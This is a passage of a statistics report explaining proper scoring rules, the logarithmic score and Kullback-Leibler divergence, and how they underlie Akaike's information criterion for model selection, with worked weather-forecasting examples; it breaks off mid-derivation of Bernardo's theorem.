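# Proper scoring rules, the logarithmic score and AIC: what links them, and what a proper score cannot settle when choosing a prediction model

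## Probability forecasts, fitted models and overfitting

Statisticians use Akaike's information criterion (AIC) to choose among candidate models for the same data. A model's AIC is a measure of how badly it fits, plus 2 for each parameter estimated from the data. The usual rule is to choose the model with the lowest AIC. Hirotugu Akaike, a Japanese statistician, first reported the criterion in 1971. According to Cavanaugh and Neath (2019), it was the first model selection criterion to gain widespread attention in statistics.

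Proper scoring rules grade probability forecasts, such as a 70% chance of rain, after the event. A rule is "proper" if forecasters can expect no better score than the one they get by stating what they actually believe. Meteorologists were the first to use these rules. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) mention in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the forecasting sites Good Judgement Open and Metaculus now grade their users with two of them, the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Proper scoring rules and AIC share a foundation, even though users of those sites don't count parameters and an ecologist comparing AIC values is usually not thinking about forecasters.

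A model fitted to data gives a probability forecast for the next observation, and a scoring rule can grade that forecast like any other. AIC estimates, up to a factor of two, the total logarithmic score that the fitted model would get on average on a fresh data set of the same size. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, which links AIC to the theory of scoring rules. But AIC is linked only to that score, and other strictly proper scores can rank two imperfect models in the opposite order, so propriety alone does not settle which model to use.

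### Probability forecasts and expected scores

A probability forecast is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, stated before the outcome is known. For a yes-or-no event, one number is enough, because the two probabilities sum to 1. *The Use of Mathematics for Deciphering the Movement of an Object* (Akaike, 2007), a lecture for a general audience, illustrates how past weather can supply this number. If rain followed on 70 of 100 past days with weather like today's, the forecast probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7.

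A continuous quantity such as tomorrow's temperature has probability zero of taking any exact value, so the forecaster states a density instead of a probability for each value. A density is a curve whose area over any interval equals the probability of landing in that interval. For instance, the bell-shaped normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 has about 68% of its area between −1 and 1. Its height is 0.40 at 0 and 0.05 at 2, so values near 0 are roughly seven times as likely as values near 2. The heights are not probabilities and can exceed 1. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 is about 4 high at its centre.

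A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat this number as a reward that the forecaster tries to maximise, while most recent work, as Waghmare and Ziegel report, treats it as a penalty. The rest of this report uses the penalty convention, so lower scores are better, as are lower AIC values. All logarithms are natural. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 0.7 for rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

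A single day's score is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, so the theory uses expected scores. An expected value is the average of a random quantity's possible values, each weighted by its probability. A fair die that pays one dollar per pip has an expected prize of $3.50. Similarly, if the true chance of rain is 0.7, the expected Brier score of the forecast 0.7 is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. For a density, an integral replaces the sum. The weights are the true probabilities, which we know for dice but not for weather or almost anything else a statistician would want to model. In those cases the expected score has to be estimated from data, and AIC is one such estimate.

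### Models, likelihood and maximum likelihood

*Model Selection Techniques* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2018) defines a model as a set of probability distributions indexed by one or more adjustable numbers, called parameters. In everyday use, "model" can also mean a single member of that set, and the difference is important here. Akaike illustrated the definition with a die that has a heavy iron ball inside and three screws that move the ball back and forth, side to side, and up and down. Each setting of the screws gives one distribution over the six faces, and the model is the die with all its possible settings.

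A model with adjustable parameters cannot be scored as a forecaster until its parameters have values. Choosing those values from data gives a fitted model, which is a single distribution and can make forecasts. If no parameter values give the distribution that generates the data, the model is misspecified. Akaike thought this was the normal situation outside artificial experiments. In his view, statisticians fit a man-made structure to get useful information out of data, and no choice of parameters makes it the truth.

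When choosing parameter values, the standard measure of how well each candidate accounts for the data is its likelihood, the probability (or density) that the model assigns to the observed data at those values. In Akaike's example, someone throws one of two dice, A or B, out of sight and reports a six. If a six is much more probable with die A than with die B, the natural guess is die A. The same probability that would be used to predict a future throw is used here as a likelihood, to compare explanations of a throw that has already happened.

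The probability that a forecaster or model assigns to several independent observations is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each. In *Overfitting, Regularization, and Information Criteria*, Solomon Kurz works through an example from Richard McElreath's statistics textbook in which it rains on the first three of ten days and stays dry on the other seven. The resident forecaster gives rain a 100% chance on each wet day and 60% on each dry day, while a newcomer gives rain no chance on any day. The resident's forecasts assign the actual sequence a probability of 1³ × 0.4⁷, or about 0.0016. The newcomer's assign it 0, because they ruled out rain on days when it rained. But the newcomer has the higher average probability for what happened each day, 0.70 to 0.58, so the two methods rank the forecasters differently.

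The maximum likelihood estimate is the parameter value that makes the likelihood as large as possible. Take Akaike's 100 days again, and a model in which every such day has the same unknown chance *p* of rain to follow, independently of the others. With 70 wet days and 30 dry ones the likelihood is

$$L(p) = p^{70}(1-p)^{30}.$$

Products like this become tiny (at its peak this one is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷), so statisticians work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and peaks at the same place:

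$$\log L(p) = 70\log p + 30\log(1-p).$$

The slope of this function is 70/*p* − 30/(1 − *p*), which is zero at *p* = 0.7. The log-likelihood is −61.1 there and −69.3 at *p* = 0.5. Because these are natural logarithms, the difference of 8.2 means that the data are about 3,700 times as probable under *p* = 0.7 as under *p* = 0.5. The forecaster who counted 70 wet days in 100 and announced a 70% chance of rain had, in effect, fitted a one-parameter model by maximum likelihood and issued the fitted model as a forecast.

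The negative log-likelihood is a sum of penalties, one for each observation, each equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what occurred. This penalty is the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel accordingly treat maximum likelihood as a special case of a broader method, which fits a model by minimising its average score on the sample under a strictly proper scoring rule. A model fitted by maximum likelihood therefore has the lowest total logarithmic score of any distribution in the family on the data used to fit it, but not necessarily on other data.

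### Why a good fit can mean poor forecasts

A model overfits when it adapts to the chance features of one sample as well as to the regularities that would show up again in another. Kurz's chapter gives a small and rather extreme example, using the average body mass and brain volume of seven hominin species, from *afarensis* (37 kg, 438 cubic centimetres) to *sapiens* (53.5 kg, 1,350 cubic centimetres). Kurz fits polynomials of each degree from one (a straight line) to six to these data.

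*R*², the share of the variation in brain volume that the curve accounts for, rises with each degree, from 0.49 for the straight line through 0.54, 0.68, 0.81 and 0.99 to exactly 1 for degree six. The perfect fit at degree six is guaranteed, because a polynomial of that degree has seven coefficients and can pass through any seven points with different body masses. Between the points, the curve can take implausible values. At 58 kg, a body mass between those of *rudolfensis* and *ergaster*, it gives a brain volume of about minus 230 cubic centimetres.

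A model can also be too simple. One that ignores body mass and predicts the average, 714 cubic centimetres, for every species has an *R*² of 0, and it would do badly on an eighth species too if body mass matters at all. Akaike met the same problem when he was trying to automate cement kilns. His equations predicted the state of a kiln from its recent past, and he had to decide how far back they should reach. If they didn't reach back far enough, they left out useful information, but if they reached back too far, they had more coefficients than he could estimate reliably from the data, and the predictions got worse again. He found no practical method for choosing, so he worked out his own way of comparing the candidates, and the search for a better-founded one led him to AIC.

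All seven species were used to fit the polynomials, so there are no new data to test which degree would forecast best. In a simulation, the experimenter knows the truth and can generate as much new data as necessary. Ding and colleagues simulated autoregressive models, which predict each value in a series from the *k* values before it, where *k* is the order of the model. They generated series of 100 to 3,000 observations from a process of order 3, fitted every order from 1 to 15, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. On the data used for fitting, the average squared error fell steadily as the order increased to 15. On new data from the same process, it was lowest at order 3.

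Forecasting well and finding the true model are different tasks, as two variations on the experiment show. When Ding and colleagues generated the data from a process that none of their candidate models contained, the best order for forecasting kept rising with the length of the series. When the true order was 10 and the model of order 10 was among the candidates, that model forecast best at 2,000 and 3,000 observations but not at 100 or 500. Estimating ten coefficients from so little data reduced accuracy more than using the correct form of the model improved it. The best model for prediction therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the process that generated it.

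Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) point out in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* that a fitted model will on average predict new data less accurately than the data it was fitted to, even if the family contains the true distribution. Any estimation produces some gap in accuracy, and a larger model usually has more room to fit the sample by chance. One remedy is to keep some data back and score the fitted model on those. The other is to estimate the average gap and add it to the score on the data used for fitting, which is the idea behind AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter.

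### A normal distribution with an unknown mean

The polynomial and kiln examples are too complicated for following every step of that calculation. The running example here is a version of the simple continuous model on which Gelman and colleagues first test their criteria, a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean.

Suppose we have *n* = 100 independent observations, *y*₁ to *y*₁₀₀, from a normal distribution with known variance 1 and unknown mean *μ**. The mean could be 0, close to 0 or far from it. We compare two models.

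- The **zero-mean model** sets the mean to 0. It contains a single distribution and has no parameters to estimate, so its forecast for a new observation is the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the data look like.
- The **free-mean model** contains every normal distribution with variance 1 and has one parameter, the mean *μ*. The variance does not count as a parameter because we know it in advance.

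The log-likelihood of the free-mean model is the sum of 100 log densities. If *ȳ* stands for the average of the observations, it comes to

$$\log L(\mu) = C - 50\,(\mu-\bar y)^2.$$

*C* equals −50 log(2π) minus half the sum of the squared distances between the observations and *ȳ*, so it does not depend on *μ*. The last term, the only one that involves *μ*, is never positive and reaches zero when *μ* = *ȳ*, so the maximum likelihood estimate is the sample mean. The fitted free-mean model is the normal distribution with mean *ȳ* and variance 1. Putting *μ* = 0 into the same formula gives the log-likelihood of the zero-mean model. Because the zero-mean model is one member of the free-mean family, the fitted free-mean model cannot fit the 100 observations worse. Its forecast for the 101st is centred on *ȳ*, which will almost never equal *μ** exactly. The zero-mean model's forecast is exactly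 right if *μ** is 0 and wrong by a fixed amount if it is not.

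## Strictly proper scoring rules

The zero-mean and free-mean models each give one normal distribution for the next observation. To compare these distributions we need a scoring rule, and a badly chosen rule can favour a distribution that we know to be wrong. Weather forecasters had this problem well before AIC existed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the usual ways of checking forecasts tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". Forecasters often found it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to analyse the weather, so they forecast something other than what they expected.

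Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed summing the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes over all the weather categories, then averaging over the forecasts. With two categories, rain and no rain, this is twice today's yes-or-no Brier score, so it ranges from 0 to 2. In his example, ten actual forecasts score 0.19, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and 20% every time 0.44. Brier showed that the best constant forecast is the frequency with which the event occurs. He gave no proof for forecasters who can vary their probabilities, only an assurance that one who puts down nothing but zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

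### A forecaster who believes 70%

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. The linear score, perhaps the simplest scoring rule, is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. An honest report of 70% scores 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it stays dry, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A report of 100% scores 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is 0.70. The forecaster can therefore expect a higher score by claiming a certainty they don't have.

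The table gives the expected penalty for several reports, with the linear score expressed as 1 minus the payment. The zero-one score is 0 if the outcome the forecaster thought more probable occurs, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the forecast is exactly 50%.

| Reported chance of rain | Linear | Zero-one | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.220 | 0.632 |
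| 70% (honest) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.220 | 0.639 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.765 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | infinite |

Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, the honest report has a lower expected penalty than any other report. Under the zero-one score, an honest report above 50% also has the lowest expected penalty, but so does every other report above 50%.

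The expected logarithmic penalty for reporting *p* is −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*). Multiplying this by −100 gives the log-likelihood for Akaike's 70 wet days in 100, so the penalty is lowest where the likelihood peaks, at *p* = 0.7. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, published in 1952. *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), a reprint of that paper, presents the idea in its abstract as a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates.

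### The definition

Write *S*(*P*, *y*) for the penalty when the forecast is the distribution *P* and the outcome is *y*. If the outcomes come from a distribution *Q*, the expected score of *P* is

$$S(P,Q)=\sum_y Q(y)\,S(P,y),$$

with an integral in place of the sum when *Q* has a density. Now fix a class 𝒫 of distributions, meaning the set of forecasts and truths under consideration. The scoring rule *S* is **proper** relative to 𝒫 if

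$$S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q)\quad\text{for all } P \text{ and } Q \text{ in } \mathcal{P},$$

and **strictly proper** relative to 𝒫 if, in addition, the two sides are equal only when *P* = *Q*. The inequality has to hold for every *Q* in the class, not just for a belief of 70%. The linear score does satisfy it when *Q* is 0%, 50% or 100%, and fails it everywhere else.

*Q* can stand for what the forecaster believes or for the process that generates the data. Under the first reading, the inequality is about incentives, and Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and applications of proper scoring rules*, summarise propriety as the condition that honesty is the best policy. Under the second, the inequality is about evaluation and means that no forecast can outscore the true distribution on average. Model selection uses the second reading because a fitted model does not have beliefs that it could misreport.

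The incentive reading also assumes that forecasters care only about their average score. A forecaster who dislikes risk might report 50%, which guarantees a Brier penalty of 0.25, rather than an honest 70%, which leads to a penalty of either 0.09 or 0.49. The scoring rule then no longer elicits *Q*. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* concludes that whoever sets the rule needs to know the forecaster's whole attitude to uncertainty before interpreting the report as a belief.

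The same rule can be strictly proper relative to one class of distributions but not another. For example, the squared difference between the mean of the forecast distribution and the outcome is proper but not strictly proper relative to all distributions with a finite variance, because two distributions with the same mean always get the same score, even if their spreads differ. It is strictly proper relative to the normal distributions with variance 1, the family in the running example, because the mean determines the whole distribution in that family.

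The logarithmic score for densities is strictly proper relative to distributions that have densities, but forecasters can exploit it when the data come from a distribution without one. Gneiting and Raftery describe a forecasting competition in which the quantities to be predicted took only discrete values, but entrants submitted densities on the whole real line. An entrant could improve their logarithmic score by putting artificially tall spikes on those values. Restricting the possible outcomes to those values, so that entrants forecast probabilities instead of densities, prevents this.

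Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying a scoring rule's penalty by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, does not change which forecast is best. Brier's original score and the yes-or-no version are equivalent in this sense, and the factor of two in AIC makes no difference for the same reason.

### Entropy and score divergence

Every proper score splits the expected penalty into a part that nobody can avoid and a part that a better forecast would remove:

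$$H(Q)=S(Q,Q),\qquad d(P,Q)=S(P,Q)-S(Q,Q).$$

*H* is the **entropy** of the score, the average penalty of a forecaster who knows the true distribution. The **score divergence** *d* is the extra average penalty for forecasting *P* instead of the true distribution. A score is proper if *d* is never negative, and strictly proper if *d* is also zero only when *P* is the true distribution.

For the Brier score and an event with true chance *q*, the entropy is *q*(1 − *q*) and the divergence of a forecast *p* is (*p* − *q*)². Each entry in the Brier column of the table is therefore 0.21 plus the squared distance of the forecast from 0.7. For the logarithmic score, the entropy at 70% is 0.611, and the divergence of a 90% forecast is 0.765 − 0.611 = 0.154. The logarithmic score's divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the basis for deriving AIC.

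A divergence can change when the true chance and the forecast are swapped, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the true chance is 90% and the forecast 70%, the logarithmic divergence is 0.116, but if the true chance is 70% and the forecast 90%, it is 0.154. The Brier divergence is the same in both directions. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, for yes-or-no events, the Brier divergence and its multiples are the only symmetric divergences that come from proper scores.

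Since *Q* is unknown in practice, nobody can calculate the entropy or the divergence of a real forecast. For a comparison of two forecasts this turns out not to matter, because both pay the same entropy and it cancels:

$$S(P_1,Q)-S(P_2,Q)=d(P_1,Q)-d(P_2,Q).$$

The difference between two forecasts' average scores on the same data therefore estimates how much further one forecast is from the truth than the other, by that score's measure of distance. It does not estimate how far either forecast is from the truth.

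The cancellation only works when both forecasters face the same occasions. Where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every day expects a Brier score of 0.09. Where it rains on half of days, a forecaster who says 50% every day expects 0.25, although the two are equally well informed. Meteorologists try to correct for this with skill scores, which divide the improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Brier's ten forecasts, for example, improve on the constant 20% forecast by 0.25 out of a possible 0.44, for a skill score of 0.57. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. The divisor depends on the outcomes, so a forecaster can again gain by hedging. For the Brier score, this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

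### How to build every proper score

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who designed Lisp, took up the general question in 1956. In a letter to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled imagining an employer who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The employer wanted a payment rule that would lead the weatherman to state his actual probabilities. McCarthy also wanted the weatherman to run the same costly experiments that his employer would have chosen to run. The solution amounted to selling the weatherman the business, along with a fair side bet on the weather.

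McCarthy's paper described all the proper scores for a finite number of outcomes, though he mentions in the letter that someone found an error affecting the two-outcome case. Savage (1971) gave his own account of the finite case and used proper scores as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) extended McCarthy's description to densities. Gneiting and Raftery's theorem covers forecasts over any kind of outcome and has a short proof.

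For a yes-or-no event the theorem can be drawn on paper. Put the true chance *q* on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the expected penalty on the vertical axis. Someone who always forecasts *p* pays *S*(*p*, 0) when the event fails to happen and *S*(*p*, 1) when it happens, so their expected penalty is

$$(1-q)\,S(p,0)+q\,S(p,1).$$

For each forecast *p*, the expected score is a straight line in *q*, running from *S*(*p*, 0) at *q* = 0 to *S*(*p*, 1) at *q* = 1. An honest forecaster always reports *q*, so their expected score follows the entropy curve *H*(*q*).

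If the score is proper, no line can dip below the curve, because a fixed forecast would then beat the honest one at some *q*. The line for *p* meets the curve at *q* = *p*, where that forecast is the honest one, so it is a tangent there. A curve that lies on or below all its tangents is concave, meaning that it bulges upwards. Conversely, any concave curve gives a proper score if the penalties for forecasting *p* are the heights at which the tangent at *p* meets the two edges. The score is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches, since each tangent then touches it at a single point.

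In symbols, with *H*′ for the slope of the curve,

$$S(p,1)=H(p)+(1-p)\,H'(p),\qquad S(p,0)=H(p)-p\,H'(p).$$

Take the curve *H*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), an arch that is zero at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. Its slope is 1 − 2*p*. Substituting gives

$$S(p,1)=p(1-p)+(1-p)(1-2p)=(1-p)^2,$$

$$S(p,0)=p(1-p)-p(1-2p)=p^2,$$

which is the Brier score. At *p* = 0.7 the arch has height 0.21 and slope −0.4, so the tangent reaches 0.49 at the left edge and 0.09 at the right, the two penalties for a 70% forecast. The vertical gap between this tangent and the arch at some other *q* is the divergence (0.7 − *q*)². Starting from the curve −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) and doing the same thing produces the logarithmic score. The zero-one score comes from a tent with straight sides and its peak at 0.5. Every forecast on the same side of the tent shares a tangent, which is why the zero-one column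 of the table is flat above 50%.

With more than two outcomes, the tangent line becomes a tangent plane, or its infinite-dimensional equivalent for continuous quantities. Gneiting and Raftery write scores as rewards, so their curves are convex (they bulge downwards) and the tangents lie underneath, but the statement is otherwise the same. A scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex function in this way. This requires that the class of distributions include every mixture of its members and that expected scores be finite, except that a wrong forecast may have an infinitely bad one. According to Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules*, McCarthy's divergences are the ones that the mathematician Lev Bregman introduced into optimisation about ten years later, now named after him.

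There are therefore as many strictly proper scores as there are strictly concave curves. Dawid and Musio point out that every statistical decision problem also induces a proper score, which is the loss from acting as if the forecast were correct. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting wet is a loss of 4, so that carrying one is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 25%. Forecasts of 30% and 95% both lead to carrying the umbrella, and so to a loss of 1. No forecast leads to better decisions on average than the true one, so the score is proper. It isn't strictly proper, because all forecasts on the same side of 25% lead to the same decision.

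### Scores for continuous quantities, and a test on weather data

The Brier score extends to a quantity such as temperature through the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which goes back to Matheson and Winkler (1976), in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*. It takes the probability *F*(*x*) that the forecast gives to an outcome of *x* or less, scores it with the Brier score as a yes-or-no forecast, and adds up the results over every threshold *x*:

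$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx,$$

where the symbol **1** stands for 1 if *y* is at most *x* and 0 if not.

The CRPS is in the same units as the outcome, and it reduces to the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. It is strictly proper relative to distributions with a finite mean. Without that restriction, the true distribution can have tails so heavy that every forecast, including the correct one, has an infinite expected CRPS.

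For continuous quantities, the linear score is the height of the forecast density at the outcome, and it has the same flaw. Suppose the truth is the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Forecasting that distribution gives an average score of 0.28. A uniform forecast between −0.5 and 0.5 scores 1 when the outcome lands in that interval, which happens 38% of the time, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.38. The linear score therefore ranks the uniform forecast first, even though it assigns zero density to the region where more than half of the outcomes fall.

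Some model selection methods also use improper scores. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of the predictive model choice criterion, which adds the variance of a model's forecast to the squared error of its mean. If the true distribution is normal with variance 1, the correct forecast has an expected penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A forecast with the correct mean but zero variance has a lower expected penalty of 1.

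To see how much propriety matters with real data, Gneiting and Raftery compared six scores on 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest of North America, from January to June 2000. Each of the 16,015 records contained an observed pressure and five forecasts from the same numerical weather model, run from five different estimates of the current state of the atmosphere. Such a set of runs is called an ensemble, and the spread among its members indicates how uncertain the forecast is. Here the spread was too small. The average of the five forecasts had a root mean square error of 3.30 millibars, while the typical standard deviation within the ensemble was only 2.13.

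Gneiting and Raftery turned each five-member ensemble into a normal distribution centred on its mean, with a standard deviation *r* times the ensemble's, and looked for the *r* with the best average score. The ensemble's errors were about 1.55 times its spread, so a sensible *r* should be above 1.

| Score | Penalty for density *f* and outcome *y* | Best *r* | Standard deviation at typical spread (millibars) |
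|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | see above | 1.62 | 3.5 |
| Spherical | −*f*(*y*) / √∫*f*² | 1.84 | 3.9 |
| Quadratic | ∫*f*² − 2*f*(*y*) | 2.18 | 4.6 |
| Logarithmic | −log *f*(*y*) | 2.41 | 5.1 |
| Linear | −*f*(*y*) | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Probability | minus the probability of landing within 1 millibar of *y* | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The first four scores are proper, and widening the forecasts improved each of them. The linear and probability scores are improper, and the forecasts that did best on them put almost all their probability near a single pressure, which usually missed the observed one by several millibars. Meteorologists had used the probability score to assess ensembles. Like the linear score, the spherical and quadratic scores depend on the density at the outcome, but they also contain ∫*f*², which grows as a forecast narrows and removes the gain from overconfidence.

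Interval coverage, which involves no scoring rule, supports the results from the four proper scores. The central 50% interval of the forecast distribution contained half of the observations at *r* = 1.78, and the 90% interval contained 90% of them at *r* = 2.11. Both values fall within the range of 1.62 to 2.41 that the proper scores gave. The logarithmic score gave the highest value, 2.41, because the five members occasionally almost agreed. The normal distribution was then so narrow that even an ordinary forecast error gave the observation a tiny density, and only a large *r* limited the penalty.

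### Two wrong forecasts, and forecasts made after the fact

The four proper scores led to four different values of *r*, which is consistent with all of them being proper. The inequality *S*(*Q*, *Q*) ≤ *S*(*P*, *Q*) compares the true distribution *Q* with any other forecast *P*, but it doesn't rank two wrong forecasts. Every candidate in the study was presumably wrong to some degree, since the true distribution of the pressure was unlikely to be exactly a normal distribution with a rescaled ensemble spread. In the first table's example, where the true chance is 70%, forecasts of 60% and 80% tie at 0.220 on the Brier score, but 60% does slightly better on the logarithmic score, at 0.632 against 0.639. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that more data won't remove disagreements of this kind between proper scores, so anyone comparing imperfect forecasts has to choose the score with the application in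 mind.

The inequality also assumes that the forecast *P* is fixed before the outcome is seen. A fitted model scored on its own data breaks this condition, because its parameters were calculated from the outcomes it is scored on. In the running example, the fitted free-mean model has a log-likelihood on its own 100 observations that is higher than that of the true distribution by 50(*ȳ* − *μ**)². The sample mean of 100 observations with variance 1 misses the true mean by an average squared distance of 1/100, so the fitted model's logarithmic score is better by half a point on average. Strict propriety rules out such an average advantage for any forecast made in advance.

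## The logarithmic score

That half-point is a difference in logarithmic score, the scoring rule behind AIC. If a forecast *P* gave the outcome *y* the probability or density *p*(*y*), its penalty is

$$S(P,y)=-\log p(y).$$

A forecast that gave 100% probability to what happened scores 0, one that gave it 50% scores 0.693, and one that gave it 10% scores 2.303. Each halving of the probability adds 0.693, whether the forecast goes from 100% to 50% or from 2% to 1%. The score is never negative for a probability, which cannot exceed 1, but it is negative for a density above 1. An outcome at the centre of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, scores −1.38.

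### Proof of strict propriety

Suppose the outcomes come from a distribution *Q* with probabilities *q*(*y*). The score divergence, the extra average penalty for forecasting *P* instead of *Q*, is

$$d(P,Q)=\sum_y q(y)\bigl[-\log p(y)\bigr]-\sum_y q(y)\bigl[-\log q(y)\bigr]=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)},$$

where the sums run over the outcomes that can happen under *Q*. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler published in 1951. The logarithmic score is strictly proper if this quantity is positive for every *P* other than *Q*.

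The proof needs one fact about logarithms: log *t* is never more than *t* − 1, and the two are equal only at *t* = 1. (The line *t* − 1 touches the logarithm's curve at *t* = 1, and the curve bends away below it on both sides.) With *t* = *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*),

$$-d(P,Q)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\le\sum_y q(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}-1\right)=\sum_y p(y)-\sum_y q(y)\le 0.$$

The last step holds because the *q*(*y*) sum to 1 and the *p*(*y*) sum to at most 1. So the divergence is never negative. If it is zero, *t* must equal 1 at every outcome that can happen, so *p*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) there. Those probabilities sum to 1, so every other outcome has probability zero under *P*, and *P* and *Q* are the same distribution. For densities, integrals replace the sums and the argument is the same, as long as the entropy is finite. Strimmer Lab's *Evaluation*, a chapter of lecture notes, calls the result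 by its traditional name, Gibbs' inequality.

In the running example, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of a forecast with mean *m* is (*m* − *μ**)²/2. This is how much worse the forecast scores per observation, on average, than the true distribution. The difference is *μ**²/2 for the zero-mean model and (*ȳ* − *μ**)²/2 for the fitted free-mean model. If the true mean is 0.3 and the sample mean is 0.35, the differences are 0.045 and 0.00125.

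The *f*-divergences are a large family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. Each averages some function of the ratio between the two probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel report that the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the only *f*-divergence that comes from a proper score. This is a practical advantage, because the unknown entropy cancels when we compare two forecasts by a proper score.

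### The total score is minus the log-likelihood

If a model with parameter *θ* assigns the density *p*_*θ*(*y*) to an observation *y*, then for *n* independent observations

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p_\theta(y_i)=-\log L(\theta).$$

The left side is the total logarithmic score of the forecast *P*_*θ*, so maximum likelihood picks the parameter value with the lowest total. The identity is exact and holds whether or not the model is true.

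The total has the same meaning for forecasters without a model. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes it as a measure of how probable the forecaster said all the actual outcomes were, taken together. In McElreath's example of two weather forecasters, the resident scores 0 on each of the three wet days and 0.916 on each of the seven dry ones. The resident's total of 6.41 is minus the logarithm of 0.0016, the probability that the resident's forecasts gave to the whole sequence. The newcomer's total is infinite, although the newcomer gave the actual outcomes a higher average probability and so has the better linear score.

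Independence simplifies the formula, but the link between the logarithmic score and the likelihood holds without it. Akaike's kiln equations, for example, predicted each state from earlier ones. The probability of a whole series is the probability of the first value, times that of the second given the first, and so on. If a model forecasts each value after seeing the ones before it, its total logarithmic score is again minus the log-likelihood of the series.

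Dividing the total by *n* gives an estimate of the expected score *S*(*P*_*θ*, *Q*), which is the entropy of *Q* plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence *d*(*P*_*θ*, *Q*). The entropy is the same for every *θ*, so with enough data, maximum likelihood finds the member of the model closest to the truth in this divergence, even if the model is misspecified. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules*, point out that estimates from minimising another proper score typically also approach the true parameter as the data accumulate, although they may use the data less efficiently.

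The first term of AIC is minus twice the maximised log-likelihood, which is twice the fitted model's total logarithmic score on the data used to fit it. For Akaike's 100 days, the forecast of 70% has a total score of 61.1, so AIC is 122.2 before the penalty for parameters.

### Locality and Bernardo's theorem

Suppose tomorrow can be dry, rainy or snowy. One forecaster says 60% dry, 20% rain and 20% snow, and another says 60% dry, 40% rain and 0% snow. If the day is dry, both have a logarithmic score of 0.511, because the score uses only the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Brier's original score sums the squared errors over all three categories, so it also depends on how they divided the remaining 40% between rain and snow. It is 0.24 for the first forecaster and 0.32 for the second.

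A score is **local** if it depends only on the outcome and on the probability or density the forecast gave to that outcome. The logarithmic score is local, and if we also want a smooth proper score, it is essentially the only choice. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, came to this result from the design of experiments. Decision theory tells a scientist to choose the experiment with the greatest expected utility, but scientists rarely know the utility of their results. Bernardo justified choosing the experiment with the greatest expected information instead, by showing that this follows from maximising expected utility under a reasonable constraint on the utility function. In the discrete form that Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, give, a local score for more than two outcomes is proper if and only if

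$$S(P,y)=a(y)-\lambda\log p(y)$$

with *λ* greater than zero. The term *a*(*y*) depends only on the outcome, so it never affects a comparison. (A score that ignores the forecast altogether, with *λ* = 0, is also proper in the weak sense, but nobody would use it.)

The idea of the proof is that an honest forecaster must have nothing to gain from moving a little probability from one outcome to another. Write the local score as *s*(*y*, *p*), where *p* is the probability the forecast gave to *y*, and *s*′ for its slope in *p*. A forecaster who believes *q* and moves a sliver *ε* of probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2 changes their expected penalty by about

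$$\varepsilon\bigl[q_2\,s'(2,q_2)-q_1\,s'(1,q_1)\bigr].$$

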